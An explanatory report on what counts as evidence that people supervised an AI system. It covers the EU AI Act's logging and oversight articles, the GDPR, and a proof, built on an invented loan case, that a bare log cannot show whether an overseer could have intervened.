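# Records of human oversight of AI: what governance standards require and what good evidence would contain

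## What counts as evidence that people supervised an AI system

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system produces and stepping in when something goes wrong. Examples include a radiologist who corrects an AI-written scan report and a bank employee who can reject an AI system's advice on a loan. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity, which requires an organisation to assign people to the role, train them, and give them the means to monitor and intervene. A person assigned to the role is an overseer. An oversight action is anything the overseer does in that role, such as approving or rejecting an output, escalating a case, or stopping the system.

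The EU's AI Act (*Article 14*, European Commission) requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, to interpret its output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output.

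Supervisory evidence means records from which a third party can establish whether and how people supervised an AI system. Auditors, regulators and courts need these records because they usually arrive after the event and have to rely on what the organisation recorded at the time. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, describes a case where supervision existed on paper. Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian scheme known as Robodebt compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had declared and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many passed them on without proper review, under targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

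### Control and oversight

The word "oversight" covers two kinds of work, which *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes as control and oversight. The distinction draws on research on company boards, where control means the capacity to start, limit or end an action, and oversight means watching what others do without doing it oneself. In AI, control takes place before or during operation, at the working level, and aims to prevent a failure. Examples are programmed limits on what a system may do and a requirement that a person approve an output before it takes effect. Oversight takes place after the event or at the level of management and policy. It detects failures, repairs the damage, or gives people a reason to avoid the next failure. Examples are reviewing past decisions, hearing appeals and reporting near misses. Manheim and Homewood use "supervision"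 for control and oversight together.

Control can stop a harm only if someone has defined the limits in advance or can judge the situation as it unfolds. It fails when harm arrives faster than a person can understand and react. Oversight after the event depends on whether anyone can detect the failure and then undo it. A bank that spots a fraudulent transfer in time can reverse it, but many other harms are permanent. Some oversight looks ahead, such as an alarm that calls a person when the system behaves oddly. Manheim and Homewood point out that this kind of oversight prevents nothing unless it is paired with a control, such as a way to stop the system.

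Manheim and Homewood also concede that oversight and control can be hard to tell apart. For example, an automated production line may have a human inspector at the end who rejects faulty goods. This could be an automated process followed by oversight, or a single system that includes a human control. They leave that choice to management and ask only that the organisation state which method it uses and what the method is for.

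Others draw the boundary differently. Overriding or stopping a system is control by Manheim and Homewood's definition, but the AI Act treats both as human oversight. Gaube and colleagues also use the term "real-time oversight" for a radiologist correcting a report on one patient. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) proposes a narrower test, under which overseers can intervene without being necessary to every decision. Under that test, requiring a person's approval in every case does not by itself make that person an overseer.

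The distinction between control and oversight matters for supervisory evidence mostly because of timing. A record of control has to show that a person could act before the output took effect, while a record of oversight after the event has to show that someone checked, what they found and what happened next.

### Loan application 4711

An invented case makes the difficulty concrete. A bank uses an AI system that assesses loan applications. At 10:14:05 the system recommends refusing application 4711. At 10:14:17 a loan officer clicks "confirm". The log holds two lines:

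```
10:14:05   application 4711   recommendation: refuse
10:14:17   application 4711   confirm
```

Under the AI Act, the company that developed the system and placed it on the market is the provider, and the bank that uses it is the deployer. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example of high-risk use, so the Act's human oversight duties would apply to a system like this one. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation moved the starting date for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

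Suppose the applicant complains and an investigator opens the file. The investigator would ask at least five things:

- Who acted? The log holds a click and a time but no name. Even a user account would leave some doubt about who was sitting at the screen.
- On what authority? The bank may have assigned refusals to this officer or only to a senior colleague, and an old assignment may have lapsed. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes a documented definition of each operator's supervisory tasks and an explicit statement that the operator may override the system.
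- Having seen what? The screen may have shown the single word "refuse", or it may have shown a score, the reasons behind it and the applicant's whole file. The click looks the same either way.
- Under which policy version? Banks revise their lending rules and update their software. The EDPS checklist calls for a fresh look at the oversight protocol whenever the system changes, because a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete.
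- With what power to decide otherwise? Formal permission may count for little. Between 2014 and 2019 Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and client advisors had the authority to override it. According to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) divides the question "Could a person have intervened?" into two facts, whether a person held authority at the moment of decision and whether that person had enough time to exercise it. Janssen treats the answer to the question as a finding, meaning a yes-or-no fact that a regulator or court must establish. A record has what Janssen calls "answerability" for a given finding if a reader can use the record to work out whether the finding is true.

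The twelve seconds between the two lines suggest a cursory review, but they are not enough to establish one. The officer may have spent half an hour on the application before the recommendation appeared, or this may have been the fortieth refusal in a row that the officer confirmed at that pace.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a hiring manager who rejects low-scored candidates with a click. It calls this rubber-stamping and treats the rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked. The ICO also counts the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a decision that significantly affects people. If the same reasoning applies to application 4711, the log does not show whether a human made the decision to refuse it.

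### Policy, log, oversight record and evidence of effect

When a bank claims to have evidence of human oversight, it might mean any of four things, and it can easily have one without the others.

Evidence of supervision might mean a policy, such as a document requiring loan officers to review every refusal. Organisations need such documents, and the EDPS checklist opens with a documented framework of roles, responsibilities and escalation procedures. Manheim and Homewood offer a template that covers the method of supervision, the risks it addresses, the part people play, the conditions under which it can work, the ways it can fail and the plan for reviewing it. A completed template describes how supervision should happen in general, but does not show whether anyone supervised a particular decision. Manheim and Homewood write that stating a human is in the loop does not demonstrate meaningful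 supervision, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise holds that a declaration of oversight does not prove that any took place.

The bank might instead point to its log of system events. The two lines on application 4711 are close to what Janssen calls a bare action log, which records that an action occurred, when it occurred, and whether the system permitted it, but not what the event means in law or how it connects to other events. Engineers can seal such a log cryptographically so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. An investigator can then trust that the two lines are original, but that doesn't answer any of the five questions.

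A record of what the overseer did is stronger evidence of supervision, because it shows what the officer looked at, what they decided and why. Organisations that keep such records often keep them only for disagreements. The EDPS checklist, for instance, calls for every override to be recorded and analysed. That is sensible, but a bank that recorded only overrides would have no entry for application 4711, where the officer agreed with the system's output. Agreement is harder to investigate, since an officer can choose "confirm" after a careful review or after none.

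Financial auditors have dealt with a similar problem for years. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies. Its *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2013) discusses reviews in which a manager compares figures with expectations and signs off. PCAOB staff wrote that checking for the signature provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review is effective. The auditor has to take selected reviews and find out what steps the reviewer took to investigate differences, what the reviewer concluded, and whether any correction followed. The guidance also distinguishes between testing a review's design, meaning whether it would catch serious errors if competent people with the necessary authority carried it out as prescribed, and testing its operation, meaning whether they did carry it out that way.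 A policy is mainly evidence of design, so auditors need records of individual reviews to test operation.

The remaining kind of evidence shows that oversight worked. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether oversight makes harm less likely and less severe, and the EDPS calls human involvement "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Even a full record of a single decision cannot establish this. It takes records of many decisions and an independent way of knowing which of them were wrong. For organisations that have no better measure, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If overseers check half of all outputs, notice 40 percent of the errors in them and correct 90 percent of those they notice, supervision corrects 18 percent of all errors (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18), assuming that errors are equally common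 in the unchecked outputs.

Override rates can mislead, because a high rate may mean either that overseers are alert or that the system is poor. The EDPS holds that a system that needs frequent intervention to work correctly should not be in production until its operator has dealt with the risks. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* therefore recommends reading correction rates together with qualitative reviews of individual cases. A record with no errors does not prove that oversight was effective either. Under the PCAOB guidance, an auditor may not infer that a control is effective merely because other checks found no errors.

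An experiment in a setting close to the loan case suggests that an overseer could leave a complete and honest record of reviewing a case without having prevented an unfair result. The EDPS reports that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,400 professionals in hiring and credit lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system and others did not, and the researchers used two systems, one of them designed to reduce bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

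### Free text and defined fields

An organisation that records what its overseers do must also choose what form the records take. For example, a radiologist at a hospital that uses AI to mark suspected bleeding on head scans might write in the shift book, "Stopped the scan tool around ten, scores looked off, told Maria." A colleague would understand this, but an outside auditor would not know whether the radiologist stopped the tool for the whole hospital or just closed a window, or whether Maria was a manager with the power to act. A program that counts stoppages across forty hospitals would probably miss the note.

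The same event in defined fields might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Stop (system halted for all users) |
| System | Scan tool, version 3.2 |
| Time | 10:02 |
| Overseer | Staff member 218, duty radiologist |
| Reason | Unexpected output |
| Escalated to | Staff member 077, clinical safety officer |

The table is based on a representation, which is a defined set of fields, types and links for recording something so that different readers and machines interpret it the same way. For example, "stop" is a type with an agreed meaning, distinct from "override", and "escalated to" is a link from the event to another person. Standard terms can lose detail, as "scores looked off" held a little more of what the radiologist saw than "unexpected output" does. An overseer can also pick a reason from a menu as thoughtlessly as a loan officer can click "confirm". Many organisations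 would want both the fields and the note.

### The kinds of framework

Whether overseers keep records in such a form depends partly on the documents that govern their organisations, which vary considerably in how binding they are. A law, such as the AI Act, binds those it covers, and public authorities can enforce it. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, those who follow it are presumed to conform with the law. A management-system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, but not for what a product must do. A voluntary framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends practices and outcomes. A security checklist sets out known weaknesses and the safeguards against them, for engineers to check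 in each system.

These documents depend on one another. The AI Act states what overseers must be able to do and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. A bank's customers or insurers may also require it by contract to follow a framework that the law does not require. An investigator in the case of application 4711 might therefore find that the bank had to comply with several of these documents at once.

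## When a record can answer a question about oversight

These documents would help the investigator only if they led a bank to keep the right records. In July 2026, Janssen proposed a test for such records, an "evidentiary-adequacy" criterion, which sets out what a record must contain for anyone to establish a given finding from it.

In *A Supervisory-Evidence Ontology for Agentic AI under EU Law* (Janssen, 2026), Janssen discloses that he works through Apparens, a consultancy that provides AI governance services, and has a professional interest in the adoption of specifications of this kind. But the central step of his argument is a short proof that anyone can check.

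### The criterion

Write E for the record, D for the finding and f for a procedure that takes the record as its only input. The procedure could be a program, a checklist or an expert's reasoning. E answers D only if some f recovers the truth of D from E, whatever happened. More exactly, for every history h that could have taken place,

f(E(h)) = D(h),

where E(h) is the record that h would leave behind and D(h) is "yes" or "no".

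Janssen then claims that E must contain both types and relations to support the findings he considers, which are yes-or-no facts about specific events and how they are related. A type marks an event as belonging to a legally relevant category, such as an override by an authorised person. A relation is a recorded link on which the truth of the finding depends: where some data came from, what an output derives from, who authorised an action, or whether a permission was still valid at the time. Janssen offers his own vocabulary of 23 concepts as one way to record these, but any structure with the same types and links would do.

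Many logs have a simpler flaw, which is that they omit details needed to reconstruct an action. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database query made by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself using software tools. The log records that the query took place but omits what the agent asked for and what came back. The paper calls such an action "covered" but not "recoverable". Adding the missing fields would let a reader reconstruct the query. The reader would still not know whether the law protects the rows that the agent fetched, or whether anyone had authorised the agent to fetch them. Janssen's criterion addresses those gaps.

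### Four findings

Janssen considers four findings: whether protected data left, whether a human could intervene, whether an information barrier held, and whether delegated authority was valid when someone used it. Each finding requires more than a bare log of events, times and permissions.

| Finding | Typing that a bare log lacks | Relation that a bare log lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data left | Which data the law protects, and which recipients are outside the boundary | Whether the outgoing file derives from protected data |
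| A human could intervene | Which step was a review with power to override, and which event gave the output effect | The overseer's current assignment, and the time between output and effect |
| An information barrier held | Which files are confidential, and which side each agent is on | What each agent's output drew on |
| Delegated authority was valid | Which actions relied on someone else's authority | The grant behind the action, its scope, its expiry and any withdrawal |

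A log might show that an agent opened a customer file at 14:01 and sent a document to an outside address at 14:02. Janssen accepts that a bare log can raise suspicion, and this one does. But to establish that the agent sent out protected data, an investigator has to know that the customer file held protected data and that the document drew on it. The log alone would be enough to prove a breach of a cruder rule. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) discusses a policy that bars a system from writing to the network after reading from a file, which a reader can check from the order of events. That policy would also stop an agent from sending out a press release once it had opened any file.

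Whether a person could intervene depends on authority and time. The log of application 4711 shows when the system made its recommendation and when the officer clicked, but not when the refusal took effect. If the bank's software emailed the refusal to the applicant at 10:14:06, the officer's click eleven seconds later had no effect on the decision.

Someone must also decide how much time is enough. To classify past cases, Janssen presumes that a review of less than 60 seconds is symbolic. He raises the threshold to five minutes for complex clinical triage and lowers it to 15 seconds for high-volume fraud alerts, provided there is evidence that the reviewer looked at the particular case. He says the 60-second figure does not come from any statute. The loan officer's 12-second review would fall below all three thresholds.

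Delegated authority can end without a bare log showing it. Suppose a manager allows an agent to approve refunds until Friday but withdraws the permission on Thursday morning. If the payment software updates its list of permissions only at midnight, it will keep recording refunds as "permitted" until then. Each entry is accurate, because the software did permit the refund. To see that the agent no longer had authority, an auditor needs a link from the refund to the manager's grant, and from the grant to its withdrawal.

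### An information barrier between two agents

Banks keep staff who hold confidential information about a client apart from staff who trade in that client's shares. Suppose a bank gives each group its own AI agent. The deal agent helps to prepare a takeover of a company called Orlo, and the trading agent suggests investments. One morning's log reads:

```
09:00   deal agent      read file 88             permitted
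09:05   deal agent      wrote note 12            permitted
09:20   trading agent   read note 12             permitted
09:31   trading agent   recommended buying Orlo  permitted
```

The log is not enough to tell whether the barrier held. Note 12 might be a summary of file 88, which sets out the takeover price, or a list of public holidays that the deal agent compiled for the whole bank, and the log would be the same either way.

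If the bank adds relations but no types, the record shows that note 12 derives from file 88 and that the recommendation derives from note 12. A reader who knows nothing else about the bank cannot tell that file 88 is confidential or that the agents are on opposite sides of a barrier. If the bank adds types but no relations, the reader can tell that file 88 is confidential and that the trading agent should not see its contents, but not whether any of those contents reached note 12. The record needs both types and relations to show that confidential information crossed the barrier.

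A stricter version of the question is whether the trading agent would have made the same recommendation if the deal agent had never opened file 88. Computer scientists use the term noninterference for the requirement that confidential activity make no difference to what the other side observes. Clarkson and Schneider point out that nobody can judge noninterference from a single run of a system, because the answer depends on what happens in another run with the confidential activity removed. They call a property of a system's whole set of possible runs a hyperproperty.

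A log covers only the run that took place, so a "derived from" link is a practical substitute for comparison with another run. A link can show that information crossed the barrier, but the absence of one shows much less, because the information may have travelled by a route that no software records, such as a phone call between two employees. Janssen therefore limits his criterion to channels where software can record the source of information. He also relates the criterion to two results from cybernetics, the law of requisite variety and the Good Regulator Theorem. However, he says the theorem covers regulators coupled to a running system, not people who judge events afterwards, and that it supplies none of the criterion's legal content.

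### A proof from application 4711

The loan case is enough to prove the core of the argument. The finding D is whether the loan officer could have granted the loan against the system's recommendation. I call two possible histories of the same morning Free and Locked, after the state of the officer's screen.

- **Free.** The officer's assignment is current and lets her override the system. Her screen offers both "confirm" and "override". She agrees with the recommendation and clicks "confirm".
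- **Locked.** The officer's assignment lapsed a week ago, so the software has disabled "override" on her screen. She clicks "confirm", the only button that works.

Both histories leave the same two lines in the log, a recommendation at 10:14:05 and a confirmation at 10:14:17, so E(Free) = E(Locked). Any procedure f that uses only the log receives the same input in both cases and must return the same answer, so f(E(Free)) = f(E(Locked)). But the true answer is "yes" in Free and "no" in Locked, so f cannot return the correct answer for both.

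Guessing does not help, because a procedure that answers "yes" with probability p errs with probability p in Locked and 1 − p in Free, and at least one of those is a half or more. A better program or a more experienced investigator would have only the same two lines to work from, so the only safe answer is that the log is not enough to settle the question.

Others have published the same reasoning. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a reliable rule must return "undecidable" when the same records fit both a world where a claim holds and one where it fails. *Can ODRL Compliance Be Determined from Logs?* (Wang, 2026), a position paper about a language for machine-readable permissions, gives the general condition that evidence determines a fact exactly when the fact is the same in every history that would leave that evidence. Wang suggests that software could search a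 finite model of a system for pairs like Free and Locked and report which evidence is missing. A bank could run such a search before choosing a log format.

The bank could distinguish Free from Locked by adding one entry that links the click to the officer's assignment, gives the dates of that assignment, and states whether the screen offered "override". The record would still not distinguish other pairs of histories. For example, the new entry would be the same whether the branch manager left the officer to use her judgement or told her never to override, as some managers in the Polish employment offices did. The entry can show that the officer had formal authority, but not whether she was free to use it.

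### Triviality and outside knowledge

The proof is trivial. It takes a few lines and would work for any record of anything, since a record cannot show what it omits. Janssen's claim has more content because it specifies what has to be present. It also requires less than a complete history. According to Wang, the evidence only has to distinguish compliant histories from non-compliant ones.

The proof does not establish that typing and relation are always the missing items. Janssen says that necessity holds "by construction" for his four findings, which means that he chose findings whose truth depends on legal categories and links. He says the wider claim would be refuted by a finding of the same class that can be settled from a bare log alone. Whether the bank confirmed the refusal of application 4711 before noon might seem to qualify, but settling it still requires a crude type, "confirm",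 and a crude link, the application number that the two lines share. If every such case counts as typing and relation, nothing could refute the claim. The criterion is more useful as a checklist that record designers can use to identify which categories and links each finding depends on.

Knowledge from outside the record can sometimes make the record sufficient. Suppose the bank can prove that its software lets nobody reach the confirmation screen without a current assignment, and that the screen always offers "override". Locked is then impossible, and the two log lines are enough to show that the officer had formal authority. In a close parallel from software monitoring, *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) proves that for a large class of properties that compare runs, a monitor that only observes a system can never reach a verdict. If the monitor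 also has a model of what the system can do, it can check some of those properties, though the result may still be inconclusive.

Janssen allows for this exception, but the investigator then needs evidence that the bank's description was true of the software version running at 10:14 that day. In effect, the description becomes part of E.

A second record from an independent source can also help answer a question about oversight. Zhao gives an invented example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The firm's policy covers emails with attachments and requires an approval on a separate server. For one email, the agent's log shows that someone clicked to confirm in a chat window, and the mail gateway shows that the email went out, but the server holds no approval. If the server's log is complete, that one email contradicts the firm's claim, even if other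 records are missing. For another email, the firm has lost the server's log for the relevant hour. Zhao calls this case "undecidable" because the lost log may have contained an approval.

Supporting the firm's claim takes far more evidence than contradicting it. The firm would need evidence that every email was recorded, and a valid approval for each one. Similarly, if a bank claimed that its officers review every refusal, adequate records of a thousand reviews would not support the claim unless the bank could also show that there were no other refusals.

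### False records and statistical findings

Typing and relation are necessary on Janssen's account but not sufficient, because a well-structured record can be false. Suppose the bank's software fills in "override offered: yes" by default, whatever the screen displays. Free and Locked would again leave identical records, now with every field complete. Cryptographic signatures would not help, because the entry was wrong when it was made. Having the right fields also does not show what the officer was thinking. Zhao notes that neither a logged confirmation nor a formal approval shows what the approver understood.

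Janssen excludes fairness and other evaluative or statistical questions from the class. Whether the bank treated application 4711 unfairly depends partly on how it treated similar applicants, so even a perfect record of this one decision could not settle the question. In Clarkson and Schneider's simpler example from computing, a service promises an average response time of under one second across all its runs. A single slow run cannot show whether the provider has broken that promise, because the average depends on all the other runs too. Likewise, the record of one decision cannot show what share of errors a bank's overseers catch.

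### The planned experiment

Janssen has designed an experiment to test whether the criterion matters in practice. Three separate panels of practitioners, with expertise in fields such as data protection, audit and AI assurance, would study the same cases in different forms:

| Panel | Record it receives |
|---|---|
| A | Events, times and permissions only |
| B | The same log with links showing where things came from, but no legal types |
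| C | A record with both links and legal types |

For each case, participants would judge all four of Janssen's findings, answering "yes", "no" or "cannot determine from this record". Janssen encourages them to choose the third answer rather than guess. Two independent coders would establish the correct answers beforehand. The main measure is the share of findings that each panel gets right. Janssen would also record how long participants take and how confident they are.

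The cases would come from Janssen's sample of 25 decisions by European courts and data protection authorities on automated decision-making. They date from May 2018 to April 2026 and concern Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions made without human involvement. As of the April 2026 paper, only Janssen had classified the cases, and a second coder had yet to do so.

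For findings that depend on a relation, Janssen predicts that Panel C will do best, then Panel B, with Panel A close to zero. He would treat the criterion as false or trivial if Panel A did about as well as Panel C on those findings. A match between Panels B and C on findings that depend on typing would count against the claim that a record needs both. The July version reports no results. Janssen had fixed the design but had not yet settled the panel size or recruited anyone.

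A win for Panel C would be weak evidence, since its members receive more information. The comparison between Panels A and B may be more informative. If a record without legal types could never answer these findings, Panel B should do no better than Panel A, yet Janssen expects it to. The likely reason is that experts can often supply the types themselves. For example, a data protection officer who sees a patient's name in a file does not need a label to know that it is personal data. The protocol also provides for a finding that depends on legal types but not on any relation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every finding in the class needs both.

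### The claim about existing frameworks

Janssen's most far-reaching claim is that no current governance framework, by itself, produces a record that meets the criterion. He grades the evidence for each of his claims and gives this one a C, meaning a defensible inference that others could contest. A single framework in current use would refute the claim if, without additions, it led organisations to record events under legal categories together with the links that findings depend on.

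There are reasons to treat the claim as open. In April, Janssen compared fourteen vocabularies and groups of standards. He did all the coding himself and noted that the technical text of two of the European drafts was confidential. In October, Zhao reached a compatible view, reporting that the available draft guidance on logging, documentation, evaluation and agent authorisation does not specify which records would settle a given claim. But Zhao had no access to the two new standards on AI logging, one international and one European, where a counterexample would be most likely to appear.

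## What EU law requires to be recorded about human oversight

The EU's AI Act is a good test of Janssen's claim because it is binding and has separate articles on logs and on human oversight. It requires logs to identify the people who checked a system's output only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. For other high-risk systems, including the one that assessed application 4711, the articles on logging, oversight, documentation and monitoring do not require anyone to record what an overseer did.

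The GDPR does not prescribe a log, but the lawfulness of a decision can depend on how much a person contributed to it, and an organisation may have to prove that contribution.

### Dates and existing systems

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text, which sets two starting dates:

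- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, recruitment and biometric identification
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices

The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the amendments.

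The regulation also exempts systems put on the market before the relevant date from the high-risk rules, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. In 2030, a private bank could therefore still be using an unchanged loan system from 2026 without any of the logging or oversight duties described below. Before asking what the log of application 4711 should contain, an investigator would have to establish when the system reached the market and what has changed in it since.

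### What each article requires

| Provision | What must exist | Record of an oversight action? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | A system that can log events automatically | Only for remote biometric identification |
| Article 14 | A system that people can understand, override and stop | No, only the ability to act |
| Article 18 | Design, quality-management and conformity documents, which the provider keeps for ten years | No |
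| Article 19 | Automatic logs, which the provider keeps for at least six months | Only if the logs happen to include one |
| Article 26 | Competent overseers, monitoring, and logs that the deployer keeps for at least six months | Only if the logs happen to include one |
| Article 72 | A system and a plan for monitoring after sale | No, though the provider may collect such records |
| Annex IV | Technical documentation on design, testing and monitoring | No |

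Article 12 requires that a high-risk system allow automatic logging over its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must be able to capture events that help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, and events that support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer during use.

Human oversight is not one of the three purposes, although the deployer's monitoring comes close. A bank that monitors a loan system would want to know how often its staff reject the system's advice, so a provider could reasonably treat an override as a relevant event. But another provider could log only errors, response times and unusual inputs and argue that these were enough. Because the logging is automatic, it can record that an officer opened a file or clicked a button, but not the reason for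 a decision, which only the officer can supply.

The Act's recitals, which explain its aims without creating duties, offer some support for a broader reading. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes recital 71, under which records and documentation should make it possible to verify compliance with the Act. The Act requires human oversight, so one could argue that the records should help to verify it. But the recital's list of the information needed covers matters such as algorithms, training data, testing and risk management, and does not mention what overseers do.

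Article 14 concerns what an overseer must be able to do. The provider must either build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to put in place. The European Commission's text requires the overseer's abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could comply by supplying a working override button, clear instructions and a suitable display, even if no overseer ever pressed the button. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which proposes records for software development with AI agents, accordingly treats logging and Article 14 as separate duties and notes that the Act does not specify a log of an agent's session.

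Janssen nevertheless considers Article 14 a stronger basis than Article 12 for demanding records that meet his criterion. He accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, and that even a well-structured record would not by itself fulfil the oversight and monitoring duties. His argument concerns proof, so it gives providers and deployers a good reason to keep better records but does not make Article 14 a recording duty.

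### Documents about design and monitoring

Article 18 of the Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, requires a provider to keep five kinds of document available to the authorities for ten years: the technical documentation, the documentation of the quality management system, any changes that an independent assessment body approved, that body's decisions, and the declaration that the system conforms with the law. All five concern how the provider designed, managed or certified the system.

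Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include an assessment of the human oversight measures the system needs. This assessment records what the provider planned, so the investigator could learn from it that loan officers were meant to have an override button, but not whether the button worked on the morning of application 4711.

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), identifies two points in Annex IV as expressly about record-keeping. One covers testing procedures, along with test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The other is a description of how the provider will assess the system's performance after sale. The Act therefore requires a name and date on a test report, but a loan officer may confirm a refusal without recording a name or reason.

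Article 72 relates more closely to the overseer's work. It requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, to evaluate whether the system still complies with requirements that include Article 14. A provider checking whether bank staff could still override its loan system would have good reason to ask the bank for records of overrides. However, the article leaves the choice of data largely to the provider and says only that deployers "may" supply it.

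The amending regulation requires the Commission to adopt guidance on these monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. A template with questions about human interventions could encourage providers to collect data on them. But the template would cover only the plan, so someone else would have to define what to record about each intervention.

### The deployer's duties and the life of a log

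Article 26 places duties on the deployer, which in the loan case is the bank. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, the bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but remains free to organise its own resources. Article 26 prescribes no form for the assignment, so a bank might issue a dated authorisation for each officer or rely on a general job description.

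Article 27 also requires some deployers, including those that use AI to assess creditworthiness, to describe how they will implement human oversight in their assessment of the system's impact on fundamental rights. Like the provider's documentation, this description covers the arrangements for oversight and does not record individual reviews.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It says the evidence should instead be a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the trigger for intervening, the route for escalation, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. This is sensible advice about proof, and following it would answer some of the investigator's questions. But Article 26 does not list these items as records that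 a deployer must create, and a record of abnormal events would leave out the ordinary confirmation in the loan case.

The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs. Under a provision reproduced by activeMind.legal, a financial institution fulfils the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law, and it keeps the AI logs as part of its documentation under that law. An investigator might therefore learn more from a bank's ordinary lending records than from anything it created for the AI Act.

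The provider, under Article 19, and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the provider hosts the loan system on its own servers, the bank may have no log, and the investigator will have to ask the provider for it.

Suppose the bank refuses an application on 1 March 2028 and deletes its log six months later. If the applicant complains in October, the log will be gone, although the provider will still have to keep the technical documentation. The authorities could argue that six months was too short for a system that decides on loans, since the period must suit the system's purpose. But the Act's minimum retention period is much longer for documents about how people could intervene than for logs that might show whether they did.

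Investigators' powers would help to preserve existing evidence and obtain testimony, but they cannot make up for a missing record. The amending regulation allows officials of the AI Office, the Commission's AI enforcement body, to enter business premises, copy records and question staff. The office can also order an operator to retain data. These powers cover a limited group of systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those that form part of very large online platforms.

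### The exception for remote biometric identification

Article 12(3) sets minimum contents for the logs of remote biometric identification systems. The logs must cover:

- the start and end of each period of use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that produced a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result under Article 14(5)

Article 14(5), the two-person rule, bars the deployer from acting on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Here the Act does connect an oversight action to a log, which must identify the overseers.

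The requirement still leaves much out. Suppose a stadium uses facial recognition to find supporters whom it has banned. Its log might read:

```
Period of use    14:00 to 17:30
Database         banned supporters, version 9
Matched input    face image 5521
Verified by      staff member 31, staff member 46
```

This log contains all four items. But it would look the same whether the two employees examined the image in separate rooms and each concluded that it showed the banned person, or the second employee saw the first one's answer and agreed without looking at the image. Nobody could therefore use the log alone to establish that the verification was separate.

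The log also lacks the times of the two checks. The period of use covers the whole afternoon, so a reader cannot tell whether the employees verified the match before or after stewards removed the supporter. The log does not include either employee's conclusion. If employee 46 had decided that the system had picked out the wrong person, that employee would still have been "involved in the verification". The log is also not required to record the training or authority of the people named.

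The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In those cases there may be no verification under Article 14(5), and so no verifier to record in the log.

### Whether Article 12 requires an operator's name

Some compliance tools and guides interpret these articles as requiring much more. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reads an organisation's answers to a compliance questionnaire and identifies what is missing. The software sorts the problems into 20 types, with separate groups for accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight. One of the logging types, "Log Structure Non-Compliance", applies when a log lacks any of these "mandatory fields": the AI system's identifier, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's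 identifier and risk flags.

All six fields would help an investigator, and an operator identifier would at least link the click on application 4711 to a user account. But Driouich and colleagues cite no article for the list. They cite Articles 12 and 19 for a neighbouring type, which concerns whether the log covers the right events, and neither article contains the six fields.

The structure of Article 12 also counts against the list. Its third paragraph requires logs to identify human verifiers for one kind of system. That rule would be largely unnecessary if the general duty in the first paragraph already required every log to identify the operator. A defender of the broader reading could reply that the third paragraph only sets a minimum for biometric systems, and that the second requires traceability suited to each system's purpose. On that view, a loan log that does not show who confirmed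 a refusal does not provide enough traceability.

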